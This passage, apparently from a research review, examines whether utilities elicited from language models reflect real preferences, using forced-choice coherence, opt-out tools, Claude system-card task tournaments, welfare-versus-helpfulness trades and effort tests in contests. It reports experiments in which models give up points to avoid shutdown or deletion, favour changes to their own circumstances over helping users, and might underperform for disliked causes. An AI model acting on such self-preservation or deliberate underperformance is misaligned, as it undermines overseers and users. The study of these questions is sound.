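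Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can create coherence. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. The fifth model, Llama 4, had averaged choices that were cyclic in 11 of 35 triples, slightly more than expected from coin flips.

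Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options but not over different outcomes, so only part of this criticism applies to them. Still, their utilities may be more coherent than the answers a model gives when it sees the options in only one order.

### Coherent answers from knowledge

Even perfect coherence wouldn't show that a model has values. Chawla and colleagues used the same forced-choice method to ask which of two American cities has more people. The answers from Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B perfectly or almost perfectly fit a single ranking. Utilities fitted to these answers would be higher for New York than for Denver, but that wouldn't show that the models value populous cities.

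Incoherence on this task came from confusion about particular facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver broke the consistency rule more than twice as often as the average triple. Coherence doesn't require accurate knowledge either. On the half-lives of isotopes, some models gave answers that fit one ranking, apparently because they had too little information about the isotopes for any of it to conflict.

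This suggests another explanation for the trend with capability. Models that score higher on MMLU have more knowledge, and a model with more knowledge of kayaks, carbon taxes and poverty can estimate more consistently how highly people would rate each outcome. Consistency also depends on applying that knowledge reliably. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that models often have the relevant numerical knowledge about two things but fail to use it when comparing them. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises consistent findings that cycles are common when models are used as judges, and more frequent in weaker models. Better judgment of what people value would reduce cycles whether or not the model valued anything itself.

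A shared standard, such as critical acclaim for films, can produce a ranking. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, with 20,000 comparisons per model. All eight favoured films that critics admire over box-office hits without critical recognition, although the hits had about twelve times as many user votes on IMDb. In each model family, the larger model favoured the critics' films more strongly. GPT-5.4 chose them 87.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano chose them 70.3% of the time.

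Jee and Shaw reasoned that a small model may know little about obscure films and pick the familiar hit by default. The OpenAI results fit this explanation. When the acclaimed film was also a commercial success, and therefore well known, Nano chose it over an ordinary hit 89.5% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the larger model. The two models may share a standard, and the larger one may know enough to apply it to more films. The ranking changed when the prompt asked for a recommendation for a general audience, so the models don't apply the critics' standard to every question about films.

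Asking a model which film it prefers doesn't specify a standard, whereas asking it to rank cities by population does. A model that consistently judges films by the critics' standard is disposed to do so, which counts as a preference in the least demanding sense, but it may still be reporting which film has the better reputation.

### Lotteries, trade-offs and convergence

Defenders of the values interpretation can reply that models do more than rank things consistently. In Mazeika and colleagues' lottery tests, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes as MMLU scores rose. This was true even when the prompt gave no probabilities, with a correlation of −0.68 between MMLU scores and the gap between the two utilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over individual candidates, although the model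 had to estimate each candidate's chances itself.

They also tested whether models value things as means to an end. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results. In one, working hard makes a promotion more likely. If a model values hard work only for its results, the utility it assigns to hard work should equal the average utility of the results, weighted by their probabilities. More capable models came closer to this pattern. When they used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made a promotion less likely, the pattern disappeared. This is a good control because it shows the formula doesn't fit just any set of utilities.

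Both results require more than a consistent ranking, and a list of memorised opinions would be unlikely to produce them. They show that capable models have a graded standard that takes uncertainty into account, but not that the models care about the outcomes. A model could estimate how desirable people would find an outcome and combine those estimates with probabilities and consequences, just as an insurance assessor can price a half share in a painting, or a one-in-ten chance that it burns, without wanting the painting.

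Trade-offs over time fit the assessor interpretation slightly better. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve. As capability rose, the answers came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which is common in people. A hyperbolic discounter might divide a sum by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months. It would take $1,000 now over $1,200 in three months, since the later sum is worth only $923 to it. If both payments were delayed by another year, they would be worth $455 and $480, and it would choose the larger sum. A discounter with a constant monthly rate would never reverse its choice because both payments were delayed equally. More capable models therefore came closer to a human inconsistency, as we would expect if they had learned it from human text.

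The last part of the reply is that the preferences of models from different companies converge. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of any two models became more similar as their MMLU scores rose. They suggest that overlapping training data causes this. Wang and colleagues found more limited agreement on enacted choices. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for types of question but 0.53 for sectors of work, where models tended to agree with others of similar strength.

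Convergence is evidence that the utilities are not random artefacts of one company's training, but it doesn't favour values over shared knowledge as the explanation. Models that learn the true populations of cities will also converge on one ranking. Learning from the same sources doesn't rule out values either, since people learn many of their values from the same books and neighbours. To tell whether a model values outcomes or only assesses them, researchers need choices in which it must give something up, such as games where it must sacrifice points to avoid a threatened penalty.

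## Opting out, neutral answers and trade-offs

A forced choice shows which of two options a model picks and, with enough repetition, how reliably it picks it. It doesn't show whether the model would rather have declined both, whether it had a preference, or what it would give up to get its choice. To find out, researchers let the model opt out, let it answer that neither option is better, or add a drawback to one of the options.

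### What each addition measures

Letting a model decline tasks can reveal differences between models that a forced choice can't. Suppose one model has Bradley–Terry scores of 3 for alphabetizing a list and 1 for writing an insulting letter, while another has scores of 0 and −2. Each model's scores differ by 2, so both pick the list 88% of the time when forced to choose. Now suppose the researcher offers each task alone, lets the models decline, and sets the score for declining at zero. The first model alphabetizes the list 95% of the time and writes the letter 73% of the time. The second alphabetizes the list half the time and writes the letter only 12% of the time.

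The zero point depends on what declining involves. A model trained to be helpful may treat skipping one task as harmless but abandoning a user as a failure, so the same task could score above zero with one way of declining and below zero with the other.

When a neutral answer is available, a model that is indifferent between the options can give it instead of always answering "A". But a model that has learned not to state its preference can give the same answer, as GPT-4o may have done when it compared lives in different countries.

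Adding a penalty to an option helps researchers measure the strength of a preference when the model always chooses that option. For example, a model may choose a kayak over a parking ticket every time and over an asteroid impact every time, although its aversion to the asteroid impact is presumably much stronger. Researchers can increase the penalty for choosing the kayak in each pair until the model stops choosing it, then compare the two penalties.

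### Task preferences in system cards

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new Claude model, and recent ones include tests of which tasks the model prefers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with 3,600 tasks. Anthropic based 3,170 of them on common uses of Claude, such as coding and writing. The other 430 covered unusual cases, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice.

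In each prompt, Anthropic gave the model two tasks, said the choice was entirely up to the model, and asked it to complete the one it preferred. This is an enacted choice, like those of Wang and colleagues. The tasks form about 6.5 million pairs, so Anthropic ran a 50-round Swiss-system tournament, which matches opponents with similar records. It then computed Elo ratings, as used in chess. These are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, and 400 Elo points equal a gap of 2.3 in Bradley–Terry scores.

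Another language model scored each task on seven dimensions. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted the ratings best. Of the Claude models tested, Mythos Preview's ratings correlated most strongly with difficulty, and only its ratings rose significantly with agency, the freedom a task leaves to the model.

The model's favourite tasks included helping a worried owner understand an old dog's blood tests, and describing its closest equivalent to having a word on the tip of the tongue. One of its lowest-rated tasks was a request from a car dealership employee who wanted to wreck a customer's car and make it look like mechanical failure. The lowest-rated tasks were similar for every model. But without an opt-out, the ratings can't show which tasks a model would rather do than do nothing.

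Harder tasks also tended to be more novel (r = 0.76) and more complex (r = 0.83), so any of the three could explain the model's preference. Anthropic's follow-up experiments point to novelty and complexity. Mythos Preview had rated constructing new languages highly, and its preference for inventing systems of music, mathematics or ecology was just as strong. When the experimenters reduced the language task to a simple vocabulary list, the model's preference for it weakened considerably.

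Anthropic also varied the question. In one version the model didn't have to do the task it picked, and in another it was told that other agents would complete the tasks it left. Other versions asked for the most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful task. Apart from the "helpful" version, the rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. Having to do the task therefore made fairly little difference, which supports the suspicion that an enacted choice is close to a stated one when the model answers before it starts work.

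The "helpful" ranking correlated with the preference ranking at only 0.48, although helpfulness was one of the best predictors of preference. A likely explanation is that harmful tasks are at the bottom of both rankings, while harmless tasks are in quite different orders. In one example, the model chose to develop an artwork about an animal's sensory world rather than a cheap water filter, while acknowledging that the filter was more useful.

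This result counts against one version of the idea that models only assess outcomes and don't value them. If Mythos Preview were only estimating how useful people would find each task, the two rankings should have been much closer. The model could still be estimating what a curious AI character would enjoy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, repeats the tournament with 3,640 tasks and adds a better-controlled test. The experimenters wrote families of tasks that differ in only one dimension, such as difficulty, and measured how often each task beat a fixed set of reference tasks. This test can separate difficulty from novelty, which the correlations across the whole list can't do.

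Avoiding harm had the largest effect that was consistent across models. Mythos 5.1 also preferred tasks that call for invention, have higher stakes, or let it decide what the result should be. It slightly preferred difficult tasks, but liked the hardest ones less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, did. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports few surprises in its welfare assessment.

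### Preferences and affect

Anthropic also measured affect, the emotional tone of the model's replies. An automated tool graded about 20,000 conversations between Mythos 5.1 and users of the Claude.ai chat site. It classed 74.5% as neutral, 24.0% as positive and 1.5% as negative. It also graded a similar number of conversations from the company's coding product and classed 92.6% as neutral.

The tool attributed 90% of the negative conversations on the chat site to task failure, such as repeated errors that the user had to correct. Abusive users accounted for another 8%. Judging by its choices, the model seems most averse to harmful tasks, but the conversations suggest that failing at ordinary tasks troubles it most.

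Part of the difference must come from how often each situation occurs. If one conversation in a thousand included a request for help with sabotage, and every one turned negative, sabotage would still account for less than 7% of the negative conversations. A fair comparison would need the rate of negative affect for each kind of task, but Anthropic reports only the causes of negative affect overall.

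Mythos 5.1 slightly prefers difficult tasks, but almost all the distress it expressed during post-training came on tasks that were difficult or hard to verify. These results are compatible, because the model chooses a task from its description, before anything has gone wrong, and can still express distress while doing a task it chose. A high preference rating is therefore a poor guide to the tone the model will take during the task.

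A test on Mythos Preview and three other Claude models supports this. Anthropic measured patterns representing emotions in each network just before the model began its reply to a task. The models' task ratings had correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal and −0.14 to 0.22 with pleasantness. "Alarmed" was among the three emotions most strongly linked to one model's favourite tasks, and "enraged" was among another's. Anthropic interprets the pattern as heightened engagement, which isn't necessarily positive.

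### Leaving a conversation

In Anthropic's simulated conversations, two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, became more and more distressed when a user kept criticising them. Later models mostly don't. A chatbot in this position normally has to keep answering, whatever it would choose if it had an exit. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, tested three ways of providing one:

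- a tool that the model can call to end the conversation,
- a particular string of text that ends the conversation if the model writes it,
- an extra message, inserted temporarily, that asks whether the model wants to continue or leave. Because position bias can strongly affect the answer, the experimenters tried both orders.

Three open models replied to every user message in real ChatGPT conversations from two public collections. A conversation counted as one the model left if it did so at any point. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the way of leaving and the collection.

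Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high. The transcripts contain replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and models left more often after another model's reply than after their own, which could inflate the rates by up to four times. One cause may be that GPT-4 often wrote "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", and other models frequently left after that reply, though the researchers don't understand why. But departures rose by a similar amount after GPT-3.5's replies, which were more varied. The inserted question also produced false departures at a rate of 22%. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

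Counting whole conversations makes small errors matter more. A model that left at random after 1% of messages would leave almost 10% of ten-message conversations. If a model leaves a few percent of conversations, the cause could therefore be occasional mistakes rather than situations it avoids.

To compare more models, Ensign and colleagues built BailBench, a set of single messages in 163 categories. The median model from OpenAI left 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.2% for Anthropic's models and 3.9% for open ones. Even on identical messages, the rates varied substantially with the type of exit and the wording of the prompt. Leaving therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed zero point, because whether a situation is worse than leaving can depend on how the experimenter describes the exit. When the exit is the same, the rates can show that a model leaves one situation more often than another,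 but they don't show how many conversations it would avoid in general.

The situations in which models leave conversations are more informative than the rates at which they leave. The experimenters studied 8,319 conversations that one small Qwen model left. As expected, many involved harmful requests or abusive users. In others, the user posed as the assistant, described something disgusting, or correctly pointed out an error, after which the model seemed to lose confidence in its ability to give accurate information. The last case resembles the main cause of negative affect in Claude, although the models and methods are unrelated.

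To test whether leaving is just another form of refusal, Ensign and colleagues measured how often models left without refusing. In the real conversations, this happened between 0% and 13% of the time. Jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. These models left without refusing in 0% to 2% of cases when no jailbreak was used, and in as many as 34% when one was. Across many models, the refusal rate on BailBench didn't predict the departure rate.

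These figures should be read with some caution. A model that uses the tool or the string may write nothing else, so its output doesn't show whether it would have refused. The experimenters therefore measured refusals in separate runs and, for each message, multiplied the probability of leaving by the probability of not refusing. If a model refuses a message half the time and leaves in exactly those cases, it never leaves without refusing, but this method estimates that it does so 25% of the time. The jailbreak also stays in the conversation, so the model may be leaving because of the jailbreak rather than the request that follows it.

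Anthropic has given Claude Opus 4 a real way to end conversations, but the model's use of it is a poor measure of preference. Anthropic instructs the model to end a conversation only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide or violence. A model that followed these instructions would stay in many conversations it might otherwise leave.

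### Neutral answers in principle and in practice

A model can opt out of the situation entirely or give a neutral answer to avoid ranking the options. Mahajan and colleagues studied neutral answers in 24 models, using 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI.

They obtained two rankings of these values from each model. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict. For the scenario ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system that must take one of two actions. A language model had labelled each action with the values that support it. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for the other action's values, and they used these results to rank the values by Elo rating.

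They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They did this with three combinations of answer formats:

| Abstract questions | Scenarios | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Much higher for most models |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

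For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The correlation rose because Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out and rank the values by the share of decisive comparisons they win. A model may consistently put truthfulness above creativity but have no general preference between privacy and justice. If it has to choose between those two, it still picks one, perhaps because of the wording or the position of the options, and that answer counts as much as its firm one. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, so forcing a choice must have added many weak answers.

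Leaving out neutral answers can also distort a ranking. If a model prefers creativity to adaptability but answers "it depends" to every other comparison involving creativity, then creativity has a perfect win rate and goes to the top of the list. This can't have been the main effect, since agreement with the scenarios rose in most models, but it could explain why some models still have a low correlation.

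In the scenarios, the same rule removes most of the data because some models answered "equal" or "depends" almost every time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model at 98% would have only 60 dilemmas left to rank 16 values. Such a ranking is mostly noise, so it wouldn't correlate with anything. The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, since they are the few that the model didn't answer neutrally, and this might be how some correlations became negative. The collapse in correlation is therefore not evidence that models act against their stated values.

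"It depends" also means something different in each setting. It is a sensible answer to whether privacy matters more than security, because the question gives no details. A dilemma supplies the details and calls for an action. If a system monitoring a clinical trial finds falsified data and answers "it depends", it has done nothing about the falsification. Forcing a choice shows what the model would do if it had to act, and only forced choices can yield a full ranking. Letting the model opt out shows that it would often prefer not to say.

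More capable models showed better agreement when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. The rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 across 16 models (p = 0.02), though an ordinary correlation was weaker and not significant (0.42, p = 0.11). There was no sign of a trend in the standard format, which forces answers to both kinds of question.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap between abstract and scenario choices by putting each model's stated ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow the ranking strictly in every dilemma. This rarely helped, and in the Claude models it consistently lowered agreement between the two. Either the models didn't follow the ranking, or they saw different values at stake from the ones on the labels. In the second case, part of the gap comes from the scoring and not from the models.

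### Giving something up

A model can give a neutral answer or opt out without giving anything up. Anthropic tested whether Claude models would give up something they are trained to value. It paired changes that Mythos Preview had asked for in interviews, such as having input into its own training, with cases of the model being helpful or avoiding harm. The model had to choose which of the two it would prefer to happen.

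Mythos Preview chose a change to its own circumstances over saving a user several hours of work in 83% of cases, but it chose such a change over refusing to write an insulting message in only 12%. Training directly targeted helpfulness and harmlessness but not preferences about the model's own circumstances, so the results give some idea of how strong an untrained preference is compared with two trained ones.

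The 83% figure comes from a prompt that introduced the experimenters as Anthropic's welfare team. Without this introduction, the rate was 59%. A note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare seems to have raised the rate to 91%, although the card is inconsistent about which prompt produced 83% and which produced 91%. The odds of choosing the change are seven times higher at 91% than at 59%. Within a single version of the prompt, however, the model was very consistent. When the experimenters asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and orders, only 8% of its answers differed from its usual one. A preference can therefore be consistent across paraphrases and still change in strength when the prompt adds a sentence about who is asking.

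On average across five models, the ability to end interactions was the least popular change, chosen over minor helpfulness only 23% of the time. Models chose lasting relationships with users 88% of the time. A model that sometimes ends interactions may still be willing to give up that ability for very little in return.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a revised set of trades and also examined the model's reasons. The model chose changes to its circumstances over helpfulness in 25% of trades, compared with 14% to 41% for other Claude models. In 71% of those choices, it argued that the change would also benefit users. Removing all responses that made this argument lowered the rate to 13%. The model almost never chose a change that would cause a user more than brief annoyance.

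These trades are still hypothetical, and they compare two descriptions. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead used a game with a score. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many as possible. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10: less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, more human oversight or deletion. In a sixth version, there is no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time. The model must therefore give up one point to avoid the penalty or get the free time.

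They tested eight models, with 50 runs at each of the 11 levels, and fitted a curve to the choices:

P(picks 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · severity)))

If β₀ is 3 and β₁ is −0.6, the model picks 3 in 95% of runs when the severity is 0, in 50% at 5, and in 5% at 10. The switching point is −β₀/β₁, which here is 5. At that severity, the penalty is about as bad for the model as losing a point. Severity 0 is a control, because a model that avoids 3 there is probably reacting to a word like "deletion" rather than to a threat.

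Six versions and eight models give 48 combinations. In 23 of them, severity had a statistically significant effect on the choices, and 15 had a switching point within the range. Mikaelson and colleagues also required the change to be large and orderly. Five combinations (10.4%) met this requirement according to their abstract, but their introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

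This is much less coherence than fitted utilities seem to show, but the two measures test different things. A model can rank deletion below a cut in computing power every time and still take the third point whatever the threat. It may not care about deletion, it may not believe the threat, or it may be following the prompt, which states that its goal is to maximise points. The game can't distinguish these explanations, so failing to make a trade-off is weak evidence against a preference.

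The combinations in which the model did respond are more informative, but even there the pattern depended on the threat. Keeling and colleagues (2024) got a similar result with an earlier version of the game, which threatened pain or promised pleasure. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points to gain pleasure, but it did so to avoid pain only when the prompt gave the intensity as a number. If one set of utilities governed the choices, replacing "intense" with a number shouldn't change whether the model gives up points to avoid pain.

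Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid penalties only to score more points later. If so, shutdown should matter less in the final round than in a game with more rounds to come, because it ends a player's chance of further points. The models' choices didn't follow this pattern consistently, so the goal of scoring more later is an unlikely explanation for the observed trade-offs.

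A single-digit answer is still a very limited form of behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared models' verbal reports with what they did in a virtual environment, where a model can act on a preference repeatedly. Mikaelson and colleagues cite them for a stricter standard, under which stated preferences and behaviour should correlate across conditions, and any departures should result from a trade-off rather than chance.

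## Whether elicited utilities predict what models write and do

If a fitted utility describes what a model values, it should also predict behaviour that researchers didn't use to fit it. Fitted utilities do well on the easiest test, which is predicting answers to questions that closely resemble the original forced choice. They do badly on a much harder one, which is predicting whether a model writes a better essay when an outcome it ranks highly depends on the result.

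### Choices without a list of options

Mazeika and colleagues asked models questions without listing any options, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They then checked whether the model named the option with its highest fitted utility. Models with higher MMLU scores did so more often, and the largest did so on more than 60% of questions.

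They report this figure without a chance rate, which would be 50% with two paintings and 10% with ten. With ten, 60% would be a good score even for a model with firm preferences. Suppose a model chooses by the softmax formula and likes one painting better than nine others that it likes equally. To name its favourite out of all ten 60% of the time, it would have to pick that painting over any one of the others 93% of the time.

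The test is still very close to the forced choices behind the utilities, because the model again states which outcome it would prefer and doesn't have to do anything about the fire. Fame alone could also produce a high score. A model that picks the more famous of any two paintings will tend to name the most famous one when it has no list, just as models favoured critically admired films. Predicting each model's answers from a different model's utilities would help check this. If those predictions were equally good, the score would reflect a standard that the models share rather than the values of any one model.

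### Advice and refusals

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether five models' preferences in one conversation predict their behaviour in another. They withhold the models' names and call them A to E. They first used each model's choices between pairs to rank 72 entities that a person might donate to. As a check, they asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single answer, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

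In new conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking implied by the model's advice correlated with its preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the amounts the model suggested correlated with its preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts contained no instruction to act on these preferences.

The advice matched the preference ranking at least as closely as the two measures of preference matched each other. Asking a model which charity it prefers may therefore be almost the same as asking which one deserves a donation. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences. The result still matters because users may receive advice that follows a ranking they don't know about.

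To get enough answers, the experimenters had required the models to begin with a statement of compliance. To test refusals, they removed this requirement and repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The number of attempts rose especially sharply when both entities ranked low.

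The reasons for refusing also varied with how much the models liked the entities. When three of the models refused to advise on the quarter of entities they liked best, they called the choice a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For the quarter they liked least, that share was 51% to 61%, and they more often said that they had to stay neutral or that neither entity was suitable.

These correlations don't show that the preferences caused the refusals. If the low-ranked entities are also more controversial, a model trained to avoid controversy could both rank them low and decline to discuss them. The ranking would predict refusals either way, which is enough for someone who only wants to know where they will occur.

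### Costs inferred from medical decisions

Donation advice calls for an opinion, but many practical decisions also depend on the model's beliefs. A model that sends a patient home may assign the disease a low probability, or it may give little weight to a missed case. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by asking for the probability of disease in one prompt and, in another, for a decision to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

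They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the expected costs are

- diagnosing the disease: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- ruling it out: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
- deferring: 0.5

A model with these costs should defer, but if deferring had a cost of 0.9, it should diagnose the disease. The fit uses a softmax over expected costs, which makes lower-cost decisions more likely, and adjusts the costs to match the model's decisions across many patients. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

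Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, implied the decision the model had made.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
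| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The comparison favours the fitted costs, however, because Yamin and colleagues scored those costs on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical tasks. A very low cost of deferring reproduces this behaviour but reveals little about how the model weighs errors. Llama's per-patient statements were nearly as accurate as its fitted costs.

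The fitted costs also changed when the experimenters added the model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt, because the models deferred less. Each model's decisions became more consistent with a single set of costs, and consistency reached 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. A high consistency score therefore doesn't mean that the same costs will apply after one more number is added to the prompt.

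The fits had some predictive value. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much the decisions would improve if the models adopted those costs exactly. The predictions correlated with the actual improvement (r = 0.56). The models usually moved towards the requested costs but often stopped short or went too far, and the fitted ratios for GPT-5 with high reasoning moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. When the experimenters supplied accurate probabilities, the predictions failed (r = −0.26) because the new information changed the models' costs as well as their beliefs.

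The stated costs in this study are a model's description of its own policy, not utilities fitted to forced choices. The study therefore supports fitting preferences to decisions in the setting of interest, but it doesn't test whether utilities fitted to choices among a general list of outcomes, such as kayaks and asteroid impacts, would predict a model's diagnoses.

### From questionnaires to games

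A more direct test of whether choices carry over comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three open models 15 sets of questions about dividing money and paying for environmental benefits, most of them taken from experiments on people. The same models also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. Both kinds of choice could be described by one utility function, apart from a constant that sets its scale:

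U = m · [ (1 − a)·X + a·Y ] − q·|X − Y| + e·E

X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e apply to money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of m that applies to the partner's payoff.

On the questionnaires, *a* was about one half for all three models, so they valued a token for the partner as much as a token for themselves. In every game, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games.

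In one of the games, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token contributed pays 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. If a is one half and we ignore inequality and the environment, keeping a token is worth 0.5 and contributing it is worth 0.6, so the model should contribute everything. If a is zero, keeping a token is worth 1 and contributing it is worth 0.4, so the model should contribute nothing. The questionnaire and game weights therefore predict opposite choices.

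To check whether poor planning could explain the difference, Abels and colleagues looked at final rounds, where there is no future to plan for. In every game, all three models still earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted. This may be because the models treat a question about dividing money as a test of fairness and a game with a payoff as something to win.

Choices in one game did help to predict choices in another. The experimenters instructed the models to value particular outcomes, such as the partner's payoff or the environment. A fit to the choices in one game usually predicted choices in a second game at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. The games therefore shared something that the questionnaires partly missed. But each game had only one wording, so the agreement might not hold if the rules were described differently.

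### Accuracy when a donation is at stake

Slama and colleagues also tested whether models perform better when a preferred entity would benefit. A user said they were in a competition and would donate their winnings to one of the 72 entities. The model answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading comprehension benchmark.

On the larger set of 9,427 questions, Models B and C were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. The pattern was regular, but the effect was tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, but its correlation of −0.24 missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. It passed that threshold on a smaller set of questions. Models A and E showed no relationship between preference and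 accuracy.

Refusals in the same task were also mixed. Models A and B didn't refuse, and Model E showed no significant pattern. Model C needed more attempts when an entity it ranked low would benefit (0.69), while Model D needed more for entities it ranked high (−0.54). Model D's results are therefore unlikely to be chance, although they are the opposite of what its preferences would predict. Something about an entity's name can evidently affect a model's performance without the model favouring that entity, so the small gains in Models B and C are harder to attribute to preference.

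On longer tasks, the researchers compared each model's five most preferred entities with its five least preferred. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. They ran each task five times per entity, which gave 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs for each group of entities. They found no significant difference between the groups for any model. If a model succeeded half the time and the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench. The tests could have detected a model that deliberately failed for entities it disliked, but not an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

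### Writing for a preferred cause

Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests are the most thorough test of whether fitted utilities affect effort. In each contest, a sponsor funds a particular outcome if the model's entry wins. An essay can always be improved, whereas a reading comprehension answer is either right or wrong. The seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.

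The experimenters drew the outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each model's rankings, which had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. A pair could differ greatly in the number of lives saved as well as in whose lives they were, so the test didn't depend only on subtle preferences between nationalities. For DeepSeek V3.2, for example, saving 1,000 Christians had a utility of 2.49 and saving one Hindu −2.87.

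For each pair of outcomes, the model wrote two entries on the same subject. Three other language models judged the entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcome. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie. Excluding ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

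This result could mean that the judges can't detect differences in quality, that the tasks leave no room for better work, or that the models ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons to test these explanations.

| Entry expected to differ | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
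| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | Same prompt without it | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome named | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-utility outcome | Children's hospital, no effort instruction | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The effort instruction improved the entries in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could detect it. Even changing "skilled" to "world-class" had a measurable effect. In the same contest, the models wrote worse entries when a win would fund a harmful outcome, even after the experimenters removed refusals, so they were not simply ignoring what a win would fund.

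The judges' verdicts also matched measurable differences in the text. The effort instruction made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, with more rare words in both. High-utility outcomes changed the length by 0.3 words for essays and 1.6 words for incident reports. Some of the gain from the effort instruction may have come from the judges preferring longer text, but a separate model also rated the essays' arguments as deeper and the translations' English as more fluent.

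If utility had a weak effect on effort, the preferred outcome should have won more often as the utility gap grew. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend, although the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Ackerman attributes a similar spike to policies. The low-ranked policy was often something like a nationwide ban on abortion, and models may have written worse for it, which would be the same effect as with the harmful outcomes.

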